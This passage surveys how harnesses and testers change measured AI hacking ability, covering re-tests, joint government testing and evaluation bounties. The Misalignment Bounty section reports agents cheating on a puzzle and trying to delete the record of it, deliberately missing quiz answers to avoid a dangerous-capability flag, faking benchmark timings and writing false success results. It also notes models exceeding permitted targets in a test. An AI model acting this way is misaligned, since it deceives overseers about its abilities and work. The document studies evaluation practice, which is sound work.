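| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved (of 85) | Loss |
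|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | |
| Smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, for thoughts and commands | 71 | 10 |
| No fixed format for commands | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No added software | 78 | 3 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| Plan by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

When the five harness features are removed one at a time, the losses add up to 21 tasks, far fewer than the 53 by which the agent using only GPT-4o beat the original harness. Some of the difference must come from changes the table doesn't cover, such as the written thoughts, the fuller history and the repeated attempts. Improvements can also substitute for one another. A model with 30 turns can recover from a wrong command, so the fixed format matters less than it would with ten. Losses of two or three tasks may be due to chance, because the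 agents' results varied between identical runs.

Retries can't account for most of the gain. GPT-4o solved 43 tasks with ten attempts in the original harness and 79 with five attempts in the new one.

The 92% score is a doubtful estimate of GPT-4o's ability on other challenges, for two reasons. Turtayev and colleagues developed the agent on the same tasks they reported, and tried a more elaborate search method aimed at the few still unsolved. The model may also have seen some of the answers in training. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven were for very easy tasks. In another case, the agent used a web address that belonged to a different task. But any answers GPT-4o had memorized were also available to it in the original harness, where it solved 26 tasks, so memorization alone doesn't explain the increase.

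Comparisons with other teams' scores on the benchmark are less reliable. Turtayev and colleagues contrast their 95% with Google DeepMind's 29%, but DeepMind used Gemini 1.0, so the models differed as well as the harnesses. They also contrast their score with the EnIGMA harness's 72 out of 100. Palisade dropped 15 of those 100 tasks. If EnIGMA solved none of the 15, it would have scored 85% on the rest, only about ten points behind.

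InterCode-CTF is now too easy for the strongest models but still has uses. Government institutes have used it in their own tests, and *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) applies it to small models that people can run on their own computers.

### GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests and in XBOW's product

In August 2025 OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5 performed about as well as its predecessor o3 on hacking tests. Eight days later the security company XBOW published de Moor and Ziegler's post *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (2025). XBOW measured something different from Naptime, despite the similarity the title suggests.

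OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 100 public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. It gave the model a Linux computer with hacking tools, made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. It also tested GPT-5 on five simulated networks, none of which the model solved without hints. OpenAI called its CTF results likely lower bounds on the model's ability.

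XBOW sells automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a customer's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. When XBOW replaced its mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models with GPT-5, the product's score on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. In a separate trial on live websites, the GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

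Neither result shows how much XBOW's harness added to GPT-5, because XBOW changed the model and kept the harness. Suppose GPT-5 would score 75% on XBOW's benchmark in a plain harness. XBOW's harness would then add only 4 points, and the rise from 55% would mostly reflect a better model. If GPT-5 would score 30% in a plain harness, XBOW's would add 49 points. XBOW's published figures are compatible with both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to run GPT-5 in OpenAI's harness on XBOW's tasks, or in XBOW's harness on OpenAI's tasks.

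The two companies also compared GPT-5 with different models: OpenAI used o3, and XBOW used the Sonnet and Gemini mixture. De Moor and Ziegler mention o3 only to say that they "didn’t get much joy" out of it. GPT-5 could therefore be level with o3 in OpenAI's tests and far ahead of it in XBOW's product. Such a change in ranking would be useful to know about, because a developer that tests with one harness can miss an improvement that shows up in another. XBOW's explanation, which is plausible, is that GPT-5 could write long, correct sequences of commands that explored a system and acted on what they found. A harness built for extended attacks may benefit more from that skill.

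XBOW had a commercial reason to credit its product, and outsiders can't repeat a test on a private benchmark. For one type of web flaw, its checking software sometimes accepted invalid attacks from GPT-5, which may have inflated the results. But GPT-5 produced no false alarms in tests for another type of flaw, compared with 18% for the earlier mixture. De Moor and Ziegler write that they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment, but they also conclude that OpenAI's testing failed to bring out much of GPT-5's expertise.

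OpenAI's own system card contains better evidence for that conclusion. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI on three kinds of hacking challenge, with up to 50 turns each. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Unlike XBOW, Pattern Labs compared GPT-5 with o3, and it found GPT-5 better, including on several challenges that o3 had failed. Its tasks, like XBOW's, were different from OpenAI's. Pattern Labs still judged that GPT-5 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, so it didn't differ with OpenAI about the risk even though it ranked the models differently.

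OpenAI's results on the simulated networks also suggest that GPT-5 could have done better. A smaller version, GPT-5-thinking-mini, solved one of the five networks without hints, while the full model solved none. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model tended to stop sooner. The number of attempts also mattered. ChatGPT agent, an earlier system, failed on the same network in all 16 attempts at its own release, but succeeded once when OpenAI allowed 30.

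### RAND's re-test with newer models

The research organisation RAND gave novices and more technical users up to eight hours to attempt hacking challenges with the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots' help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

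The tasks stayed the same, but the models were newer and ran in an agent harness, which let them execute commands themselves instead of advising a person. Success also no longer depended on a person understanding the advice, carrying it out and reporting the result. Any of these three changes could have turned failure into success, and the two studies can't show how much each contributed.

Palisade had already entered the agent harness Claude Code in both of its contests in March 2025, months before RAND's participants used their chatbots. Claude Code solved 19 of the 20 challenges in AI vs. Humans. Some of the ability that Sperisen and colleagues found in 2026 may therefore have been available in 2025 to anyone who used an agent. Running the August 2025 models in Claude Code on RAND's challenges would test this. Giving novices the 2026 models as ordinary chatbots would show how much the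 newer models help without the harness.

The runs in the re-test were not fully independent either. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using the progress another had already made on the same target. They present this as a finding about real attacks, since a criminal's agent could also build on an earlier break-in. But in a comparison of models, each run should start from a clean copy of the target.

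How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Someone defending a hospital's computers needs to know what a novice can do today, and RAND's result is fairly direct evidence of that for unpatched systems without active defenders. A developer that wants to know how far its last round of testing fell short needs to separate the model's effect from the harness's. The 2025 tests may have been adequate for the models of the time if the model accounts for most of the gain, but if the harness does, the tests missed an ability those models already had.

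### When outside tests roughly agree

Re-tests don't always uncover a large underestimate. Terminal-Bench is a set of difficult programming and computer tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. It is not a hacking test, but several organisations have run the same models on it. The developers' figures for version 2.1 come from R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Terminus 2, the benchmark makers' own harness, comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). The other scores come from Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard.

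| Model | Developer's figure | Leaderboard, in the developer's coding agent | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | Not listed | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 78.9% | Not listed |

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all the scores lie within 4 points of one another. GPT-5.5 has the widest range, about 10 points, and roughly half of that is the gap between OpenAI's Codex and Terminus 2. Each leaderboard score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so small differences may be due to chance. Even the 10-point range is far smaller than Naptime's gain on buffer overflows, probably because, as in METR's comparison, none of the harnesses kept the model from running commands.

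For all four models, the developer's programming score is also the highest, the opposite of the pattern in the hacking scores. Developers advertise their programming results, so they have good reason to elicit as much as they can, whereas a high score on a test of dangerous ability may delay a release. Four models on one benchmark can't establish that incentives explain the contrast. But even when outsiders' programming scores agree with a developer's, that gives little reassurance about the same company's hacking scores.

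A developer that publishes a score for a competitor's model may not have run the test itself. OpenAI's comparison chart gives Opus 4.8 a score of 78.9%, the same as the leaderboard's, so OpenAI may have copied it.

Comparisons on the current version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, need particular care because the tasks have changed. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* says this version dropped eight of the previous 74 tasks and revised 20. Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 42.0% on version 4.0, according to OpenAI's table as reproduced by the software company Vellum. The same table puts GPT-6 Astra at 57.7%. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the benchmark independently, gives 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra in its own *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. The two figures are fairly close, but the second can't confirm the first because they are for different versions of the model.

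## Government institutes testing the same models

In July 2025, government institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran the same two models on the same hacking tasks. Using the same models avoided the main weakness of re-tests that changed both the model and the harness. But the institutes also shared a harness and a test environment, so they acted more like one elicitation team than three. An institute that tests a developer's unreleased model does work separately from the developer, but the two rarely use the same tasks.

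### The joint exercise of July 2025

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint exercise of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the other part, on hacking. The network was more interested in learning how to test agents than in the scores.

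UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two openly released models, identified only as Model E and Model F. They used Cybench's 40 professional-level CTF tasks and 79 tasks from InterCode-CTF, an easier benchmark on which Palisade had earlier raised GPT-4o's score from 30% to 92%. All three started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a temperature of 0.7, and tools for running Bash and Python commands. They then divided up the settings to vary.

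| Setting | Values tried | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 | Lower at high temperatures, for Model E only |
| Token limit | 5 million instead of 2.5 million | Almost none |
| Prompt | Two versions with extra instructions on reasoning | Not significant |
| Tools | Bash or Python tool removed | Not significant |

The benchmark affected success rates far more than any of these settings did. With the standard prompt and a temperature of 1.0, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on InterCode-CTF and 10.5% on Cybench. Model F's success rates were 56.5% and 8.2%.

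To separate the effects, Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the runs. They let difficulty vary by task and started from the assumption that a setting has no effect. The data clearly contradicted that assumption only for temperature, and only in Model E.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 on InterCode-CTF made Model E try more than twice as many distinct commands, but its average score fell by 39%. (The list of key findings names Model F instead, apparently by mistake, since the detailed analyses all attribute the decline to Model E.) Model F was steadier, but this may be due to its settings rather than the model itself, since it could choose only among the 64 most likely tokens at each step, while Model E had no such filter.

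The other results don't show that elicitation matters little. Removing the Python tool left Python installed, so the models ran it through Bash. On InterCode-CTF, token use rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Under a tighter token limit, the same change might have made the models succeed much less often. The institutes also had time to test only two alternative prompts, and they didn't try the larger changes that had helped in other tests, such as choosing among many candidate answers.

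### Failures that more tokens could not fix

Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Model E often repeated itself, and in 55% of its InterCode-CTF and Cybench attempts two consecutive pieces of reasoning were nearly identical. Model F seldom reached the limit, and it gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts.

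An elicitation team that read these transcripts would probably have tried to correct both behaviors. It could have set the harness to interrupt Model E whenever it repeated a command, and removed the tool that let Model F quit. Seah and colleagues measured the behaviors but didn't test these fixes. One of the alternative prompts did lower the rate at which Model F gave up, to between 30% and 33%, but it didn't raise the model's score.

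Results also varied between attempts at the same task. On InterCode-CTF, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks (49%) in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did so on 45 (57%). If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time and three institutes each try it once, the chance that all three get the same result is 0.3³ + 0.7³, or 37%. They will usually disagree even with identical harnesses, so a difference between teams can't be credited to better elicitation without repeated attempts.

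Because of this variation, the score depends on how successes are counted. A task solved in three of ten attempts adds 30% of a task to the average, but counts in full if one success is enough. Seah and colleagues suggest counting tasks the second way in future exercises. This better indicates what a hacker could do when failed attempts have little downside and a success is easy to recognise. It could also change the conclusion about temperature, because more varied attempts might solve more tasks at least once even if the average falls.

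### Faults in the shared environment

The three institutes ran the same software, so agreement between their results couldn't reveal faults in it. Their version of Cybench and its agents came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which didn't take part in the exercise. UK AISI also suggested code for converting each model's output into a standard form that the testing software could use.

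The institutes found several faults by reading transcripts. They first had a language model scan the baseline runs on InterCode-CTF. About half of the runs had a file error, such as an attempt to open a missing or damaged file. Failures to reach the internet, usually together with missing applications, occurred in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks but in very few easy ones.

This pattern suggests that the environment made some tasks hard. Seah and colleagues classed a task as hard if the agents solved it in less than half of their attempts, so an easy problem that needed a blocked download would have counted as hard. Difficulty could also have led agents to go online, since an agent that is stuck may look for help there. Only rerunning the tasks in a repaired environment would show how much each explanation contributes.

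Two tasks show how such faults arise. In one, both agents failed all ten attempts. An agent had tried to download a file, but its virtual machine couldn't find the web address, although the institutes could open the file in an ordinary browser. In the other, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this error for four failures in ten attempts. But the agent's listing of the folder showed the right name, so a more careful model could have recovered.

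A search for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable" found possible faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on InterCode-CTF and 13% of Model E's. In the extreme case where all of these attempts would have succeeded without faults, Model F's average would rise from 56.5% to about 74% and Model E's from 67.5% to about 72%, reversing their order. The true effect is probably much smaller, because the search also catches delays that a model causes itself, for example by trying to factor a huge number. But the calculation shows that a shared fault can affect some models more than others.

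The translation of tool calls may have been another source of shared error. Model F called a non-existent tool at least once in 33% of its attempts, and the tool's name was usually "unknown". Seah and colleagues treat these calls as hallucinations, in which the model made up the tool. But "unknown" would be an odd name to make up, and it could instead be a label that the software gave to calls it failed to read. Model E once wrote out a call to its give-up tool, saw no effect, and wrote the same call again on the next turn. The model may have been stuck in a loop, or the harness may not have recognised the call. A second team with its own translation code could have quickly distinguished model errors from software errors.

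Testers impose some obstacles deliberately, such as blocking internet access, because an agent with free access could attack real systems. OpenAI reports that models went beyond the permitted targets in some runs of a UK AISI test in July 2026. But testers who block the internet still have to supply the files and programs that the tasks require.

### Who designed the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who designed the tests and who ran the models in the network's three published exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a November 2024 pilot on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The second followed in February 2025, and the July exercise was the third. The institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while the other members' roles varied.

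| Institute | Documented design role, July 2025 | Ran models |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Led the hacking part and supplied the statistical method | Yes |
| Australia | Added metrics | Yes |
| EU AI Office | None | Yes |
| Kenya | Wrote ten new fraud tasks and their tools | No record |

Adan and colleagues call the EU AI Office's position "execution without design". The office could confirm that the tests ran as intended, but it had little opportunity to find a method the UK had missed. Kenya had the opposite problem, because it could propose tasks, but others ran them and set the scoring rules.

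The records combine both parts of the exercise, so Australia's added metrics may belong to the part on fraud and leaks. In that case, the UK would be the only one of the three testing institutes with a documented role in designing the hacking tests. Adan and colleagues caution that a published report may leave out some of an institute's work. They also can't tell whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it.

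They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They are concerned with whether countries can evaluate AI on their own terms, but the same change would help elicitation. Leading a part is not quite enough for elicitation, because the lead institute could still give its harness to everyone else.

A shared harness made sense for measuring the effect of temperature, since using three different harnesses would have made that effect harder to isolate. The network could also check elicitation by adding a second stage, in which each institute would get the same models, tasks and token budget, build its own harness, and keep its methods private until all the scores were in. Differences larger than chance would then be evidence of differences in the institutes' methods, and if only one institute solved a task, that would show that the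 others had failed to elicit the capability.

### GPT-5.5 before its release

Institutes also test models that developers have not yet released. In late 2024 the American and British institutes did this together for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 summarised tests by both institutes, by OpenAI itself and by Irregular, a security firm.

OpenAI gave each institute two checkpoints (saved versions of a model). The first represented the version OpenAI planned to release, and the second refused fewer hacking requests. CAISI's experts used the first and switched to the second when they ran into refusals.

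| Tester and test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 15 simulated networks, at least one success in 16 attempts | 14 solved | 11 solved |
| UK AISI: expert-level tasks, one attempt | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| UK AISI: expert-level tasks, at least one success in five attempts | 90.5% | 71.4% |
| UK AISI: 32-step attack on a company network | 1 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Irregular: 11 long attack scenarios | 7 solved | 5 solved |

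All three testers ranked GPT-5.5 above GPT-5.4, so the improvement is unlikely to come from one tester's harness. But the testers used different tasks, so the table can't show whether any of them elicited more from GPT-5.5 than the others did.

CAISI's findings also depended on the method. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's CTF challenges and on a test of finding software flaws, but experts who probed the model themselves saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex. On one of OpenAI's simulated networks, which required getting past a firewall, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded, GPT-5.4 failed in all 16 attempts, and GPT-5.5 succeeded. GPT-5.4 may have been worse at this task than the older model, or the harness or prompt may have suited it less well.

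The testers' conclusions are compatible. UK AISI thought GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help, once someone had given it access. OpenAI judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level, which requires new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

### One, two or three completions out of ten

UK AISI calls its 32-step attack The Last Ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the simulated network has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts without any passwords and must reach a protected database. UK AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the original harness as a standard ReAct loop with Kali Linux and other hacking tools. The harness condensed older text so a run could continue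 for up to 100 million tokens.

Published counts of GPT-5.5's completions differ. OpenAI's card gave 1 of 10. UK AISI's report of 30 April gave 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 3 of 10.

| Source | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card, April 2026 | 1 of 10 | Not named; best of any model 3 of 10 |
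| UK AISI's report of 30 April, as given by Axios | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| UK AISI's post, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

All the results are UK AISI's, and OpenAI only passed one of them on, so the differences don't come from rival teams. UK AISI says Claude Mythos Preview's score rose from 3 to 6 because Anthropic had given the institute a newer checkpoint. The two scores published under that product name therefore belonged to different versions of the model. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

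UK AISI gives no such explanation for GPT-5.5, and a later web version of OpenAI's card still has 1 of 10. The institute may have repeated the test, received another checkpoint or changed the set-up. If it ran ten new attempts each time, chance alone could explain the different counts. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 27% chance of exactly one success in ten attempts, 30% of two and 20% of three. But if the three counts describe the same ten runs, someone must have corrected or re-scored the results.

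Whatever the cause, the move from 1 to 3 is weak evidence of better elicitation. OpenAI counts one success as a pass on its own simulated networks, and by that rule all three counts would pass. With so few attempts, steps completed are also more informative than full completions, which don't distinguish a run that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 2.

The results on expert-level tasks changed in a similar way. OpenAI's card reports that GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on a single attempt, second among the models UK AISI had tested. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 71.4% from the institute's later report, ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6%. The published percentages are all consistent with 21 tasks and five attempts at each. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 went from 70 to 75 successes in 105 attempts, and those five moved it from second place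 to first. The card gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, far larger than the change.

### Token limits that stop being enough

Seah and colleagues found that Models E and F stopped benefiting from extra tokens before one million. They warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and in UK AISI's 2026 tests, performance on The Last Ones was still improving at 100 million tokens. A token limit that is high enough for one model can therefore hide much of what the next one can do, even on the same tasks.

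UK AISI still uses the 2.5 million token limit to measure how the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, known as their time horizon, has grown. It acknowledges that the limit and its simple harness understate what models can do, but it needs to test every model under the same conditions to compare them over time. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate their time horizon.

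The limit's effect shows up in the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. If several institutes had adopted the same limit, they would all have underrated GPT-5.5 on the sixth task, and comparing their scores wouldn't have revealed the error.

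## Bounties that pay outsiders for harnesses and tests

When institutes share a harness, its faults affect all their results. One remedy is to pay outsiders to build different ones. On 5 November 2024, eight months before the joint exercise, UK AISI announced a bounty for agent harnesses and for tests of dangerous abilities. Palisade's 2025 Misalignment Bounty instead paid for examples of agents misbehaving.

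### The UK institute's offer

In *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*, Wang, Arbeid and colleagues asked outsiders to submit tests and harnesses. The tests were to measure whether an agent working alone could do something risky, such as copying itself across the internet. The harnesses were to improve results on planning, execution and coding tasks, so that the institute wouldn't underestimate what a model could do.

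Entrants first submitted a test design or a harness proposal, which the institute's technical staff reviewed. Those who passed then built their entries, with feedback along the way, and had until 15 March 2025 to deliver them. People building tests received £2,000 for computing at the start of this stage. The institute announced no such payment for harnesses.

At first, UK AISI left the size of the final payment to its own discretion. In a later version of the notice, it expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional work. It also moved the deadline for designs from 30 November to 14 December because interest was higher than expected.

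At these rates, £15,000 buys 75 to 150 hours, or two to four weeks of one person's full-time work. The 500 hours spent on CAI, the best agent in Palisade's hacking contests, would have cost £50,000 to £100,000. The published range applies to tests, and the institute might have priced harnesses differently. But similar sums would have suited someone adapting an existing harness better than someone building a strong one from scratch. The institute did want adaptations, and had listed existing harnesses for entrants to convert to Inspect, its open-source testing software.

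*Getting started with model evaluations*, a blog post by a would-be applicant, explains that Inspect divides a test into three parts: a dataset of questions and expected answers, a solver that manages the model's work, and a scorer. Every harness in the bounty had to be an Inspect solver. The institute could therefore test a purchased harness on its own tasks, using a model it chose, and compare the score with its basic agent's. Palisade's contests couldn't provide this comparison because the teams chose their own models. The institute would still need to try several models, since Starace found that a harness can help one company's models and not another's.

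### Judging criteria and ownership

UK AISI put the detailed judging criteria and the terms on intellectual property in a separate document, *Request for Evaluations and Agent Scaffolding*. It also referred entrants to its minimum requirements for tests, which Black, Arbeid and colleagues, in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, set out:

- Software must do all the scoring.
- The author must show that a person or a leading model has completed at least one example, or one in each category if the test has several.
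- The author must run the test on a leading model and read the logs for faults that could lower its score.
- The test must not encourage an agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world, though it may simulate such acts.

Black and colleagues also recommend tasks hard enough to remain useful for one to two years. They advise task writers to ask an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have tools that make it easier, and a tester who doesn't know about those tools may underestimate the agent. They warn against strict answer formats, which can also lead testers to underestimate the agent.

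These checks might have caught the grader in CORE-Bench that rejected correct answers, or the misnamed file in InterCode-CTF. But a test with 20 examples in one category could meet the requirement for one solved example even if the other 19 were broken, and the author would have to notice the faults in the logs.

The institute offered to buy or license harnesses. A sale could prevent the author from selling the harness to anyone else, whereas a licence would normally let the author keep it and find other customers. A company such as Alias Robotics, which sells a product that works with its harness, would probably accept only a licence.

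According to Black and colleagues, the institute adds each accepted test to its private collection and takes over its upkeep. The author must include a unique string of characters so the institute can detect whether the test has ended up in a model's training data. Keeping tests private makes such leaks less likely, but it also prevents other teams from finding faults in the tests.

### Entries and results

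The first stage was easy to enter. Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations* advertised a one-day event in London where people would attend two workshops and then design tests for the bounty in an afternoon. Forty-nine people signed up. The event had its own £3,400 in prizes, and its judges worked separately from the institute. *Getting started with model evaluations* (2024) describes hearing of the bounty two days before a deadline and only later noticing that the first stage required a design and no code. It also describes being unsure whether a few prompts that broke a model would make a large enough entry.

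UK AISI doesn't appear to have published how many entries it received, which ones it bought or whether it used them. Some of the staff who announced the bounty later worked on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues that measures whether agents could copy themselves and keep running. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists a benchmark for early signs of self-replication among the institute's achievements. Self-replication was also the bounty's main example, but it is unclear whether any of the tasks came from entrants.

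There is even less evidence about the harnesses. In its published 2026 hacking tests, the institute still used a simple harness, partly to keep results comparable over time, but it may have bought better ones and used them elsewhere. Without a published comparison, readers can't tell from the bounty whether paying outsiders improves elicitation.

### Palisade's Misalignment Bounty

Palisade's programme ran from 5 August to 9 September 2025. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that it drew 295 submissions and that nine won awards: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. The awards totalled $3,750, or about $13 per submission.

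Each entrant supplied a prompt, a description and a container (a packaged, isolated computer environment that others can run). Palisade then ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 in the container, using the entrant's prompt. A language model searched the logs for genuine misbehaviour, and people analysed the examples and chose the winners.

Palisade had eight criteria. A case had to be within reach of current or near-future AI, be plausible, involve real harm or an ethical violation, and arise without a contrived prompt. It also had to be new, pose a threat that non-experts could grasp, take only two or three sentences to explain, and have "viral potential". Half of these criteria concern how well a case would work with the public, which fits Palisade's aim of raising awareness of AI risks.

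In the winning entry, the agent had to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving a stack of disks between three positions. The instructions required it to work out every move without programming. Instead, it wrote a program that generated all 255 moves. When the game's software created a file recording the cheating, the agent tried to delete it.

Finding such a case differs from raising a score. An elicitation team must make a model succeed on tasks someone else chose, and its harness is useful only if it works on many of them. Someone looking for misbehaviour can choose the task, prompt and environment, and needs only one case that others can reproduce. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could refine a case until it met the criteria, and that this differs from finding unprompted misbehaviour in ordinary use. They didn't test whether small changes to a prompt would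 stop the behaviour. The awards therefore show that an agent can behave in these ways, but not how often it does.

The two aims overlap in one entry, in which the agent took a quiz on cybersecurity. According to a file, a score of nine or ten out of ten would mark the model as too dangerous to release. The agent wrote down the correct answers and then planned to get two wrong to score eight. A tester who saw only the score would have underestimated the agent's ability.

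Other entries show how a score can be too high. One agent had to recommend the fastest of three algorithms and found that the software grading its report rewarded a large difference in speed. It reported 5.21 seconds for an algorithm that had taken 0.7 seconds. In another entry, GPT-5 failed to guess a number and wrote "SUCCESS" into the results file. A bounty that paid for higher scores without checking how the agent got them could pay for harnesses that encourage such behaviour.

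### Prizes, bounties and contracts

A ranked prize can draw more work than the organiser pays for. Suppose ten teams each spend 50 hours competing for a single prize of £15,000. The organiser gets 500 hours of work at £30 an hour, while the same money would buy 75 to 150 hours at the UK rates. But nine teams earn nothing, and no team wants to help a rival by sharing a useful method before the deadline, so several may spend their hours discovering the same thing.

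Teams lose less by sharing ideas when a bounty pays for every accepted result. UK AISI offered to match applicants who had similar ideas, which would make little sense in a contest with one winner. Matching reduces duplicated work, but it also makes the teams less independent.

The buyer can also pay for harnesses that solve different tasks. Suppose the institute's basic harness solves 40 of 100 tasks with a given model. Team A's harness solves those 40 and ten more. Team B's solves only 45, but 15 of them are tasks that the basic harness failed. A prize for the highest score goes to Team A. If the institute pays for each newly solved task instead, Team B earns more, and its results combined with those of the basic harness show that the model can solve at least 55 of the tasks. For a fair comparison, all three harnesses would need the same limits on computing and attempts.

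The two stages of the UK bounty also reduced the risk to entrants. Suppose a design takes eight hours and one in ten goes forward. Building the test then takes 60 hours, and the institute accepts four in five finished tests and pays £9,000 for each. An applicant would earn an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × £9,000 = £720 for an average of 8 + 0.1 × 60 = 14 hours of work, or about £51 an hour. If everyone had to build the whole test before learning whether their design was selected, earning the same £720 would take 68 hours, or less than £11 an hour.

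In practice the formats overlap. The Misalignment Bounty resembled a prize contest, since the judges picked the most compelling entries. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reproduces a scheme in which a bounty pays for findings, while a contract pays for the work whatever it finds. UK AISI's programme was closer to contract work because, although it paid only for work it accepted, it based the amount largely on the hours required.

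Kucenko and colleagues found five programmes that paid outsiders to look for bias in AI systems, and all five ran as contests with a time limit. Twitter's 2021 contest offered $3,500 for first place and $1,000 each for the most innovative and the most generalisable entry, so a contest can reward variety too. Its scoring rules gave more points to harms that affected more users. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, objected that this discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups. A bounty that paid the same amount for every newly solved task would similarly draw teams to the easiest ones.

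Some bounties encourage as much secrecy as prizes do. If only the first person to find something gets paid, as with the main awards in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), competitors have a strong reason to keep their methods secret. *AI Safety Bounties*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, warns that AI companies may also require entrants to keep their findings private. Such a bounty would pay people not to publish failures they might otherwise have made public. Palisade avoided this by publishing the submissions.

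### Entrants who game the criteria

Payment attracts people who try to meet the criteria without caring much about their purpose. Two of Palisade's nine awards went to nearly the same number-guessing challenge, once with o3 and once with GPT-5. The prompt told the agent that judges would look at only one file and generally wouldn't review the logs, which nearly invites cheating. These awards seem hard to reconcile with Palisade's own criteria of novelty and no contrived prompts, although Turtayev and colleagues mark such nudges in their report.

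With harnesses, the buyer has better defences. It can run each entry on tasks the entrant has never seen, try it with several models, and read the successful runs before paying. If a harness still raises the score by legitimate means, the entrant's motives don't matter. Paying by the hour also tempts entrants to exaggerate their hours. UK AISI limited this by basing payment on the development time a task required, as well as on how well the result met its criteria.

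Such checks take time. At half an hour each, reading Palisade's 295 submissions would have taken about 148 hours and, at £100 an hour, cost nearly £15,000, several times the value of the awards. Large prize contests face the same problem. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner's account of entering a contest to find failures in an open OpenAI model, mentions more than 600 submissions. The UK institute's first stage avoided some of this cost, because a reviewer can reject a poor design faster than a finished test.

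### Firms with better-paid work

Serious firms may also ignore a bounty because they can earn more elsewhere. The start-ups that stayed away from Palisade's first hacking contest may have done so for this reason, and UK AISI has offered far larger sums under ordinary contracts. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a public procurement listing, names Rethink Priorities UK as the supplier for one such contract and values it at £5 million, equal to about 333 bounty payments of £15,000.

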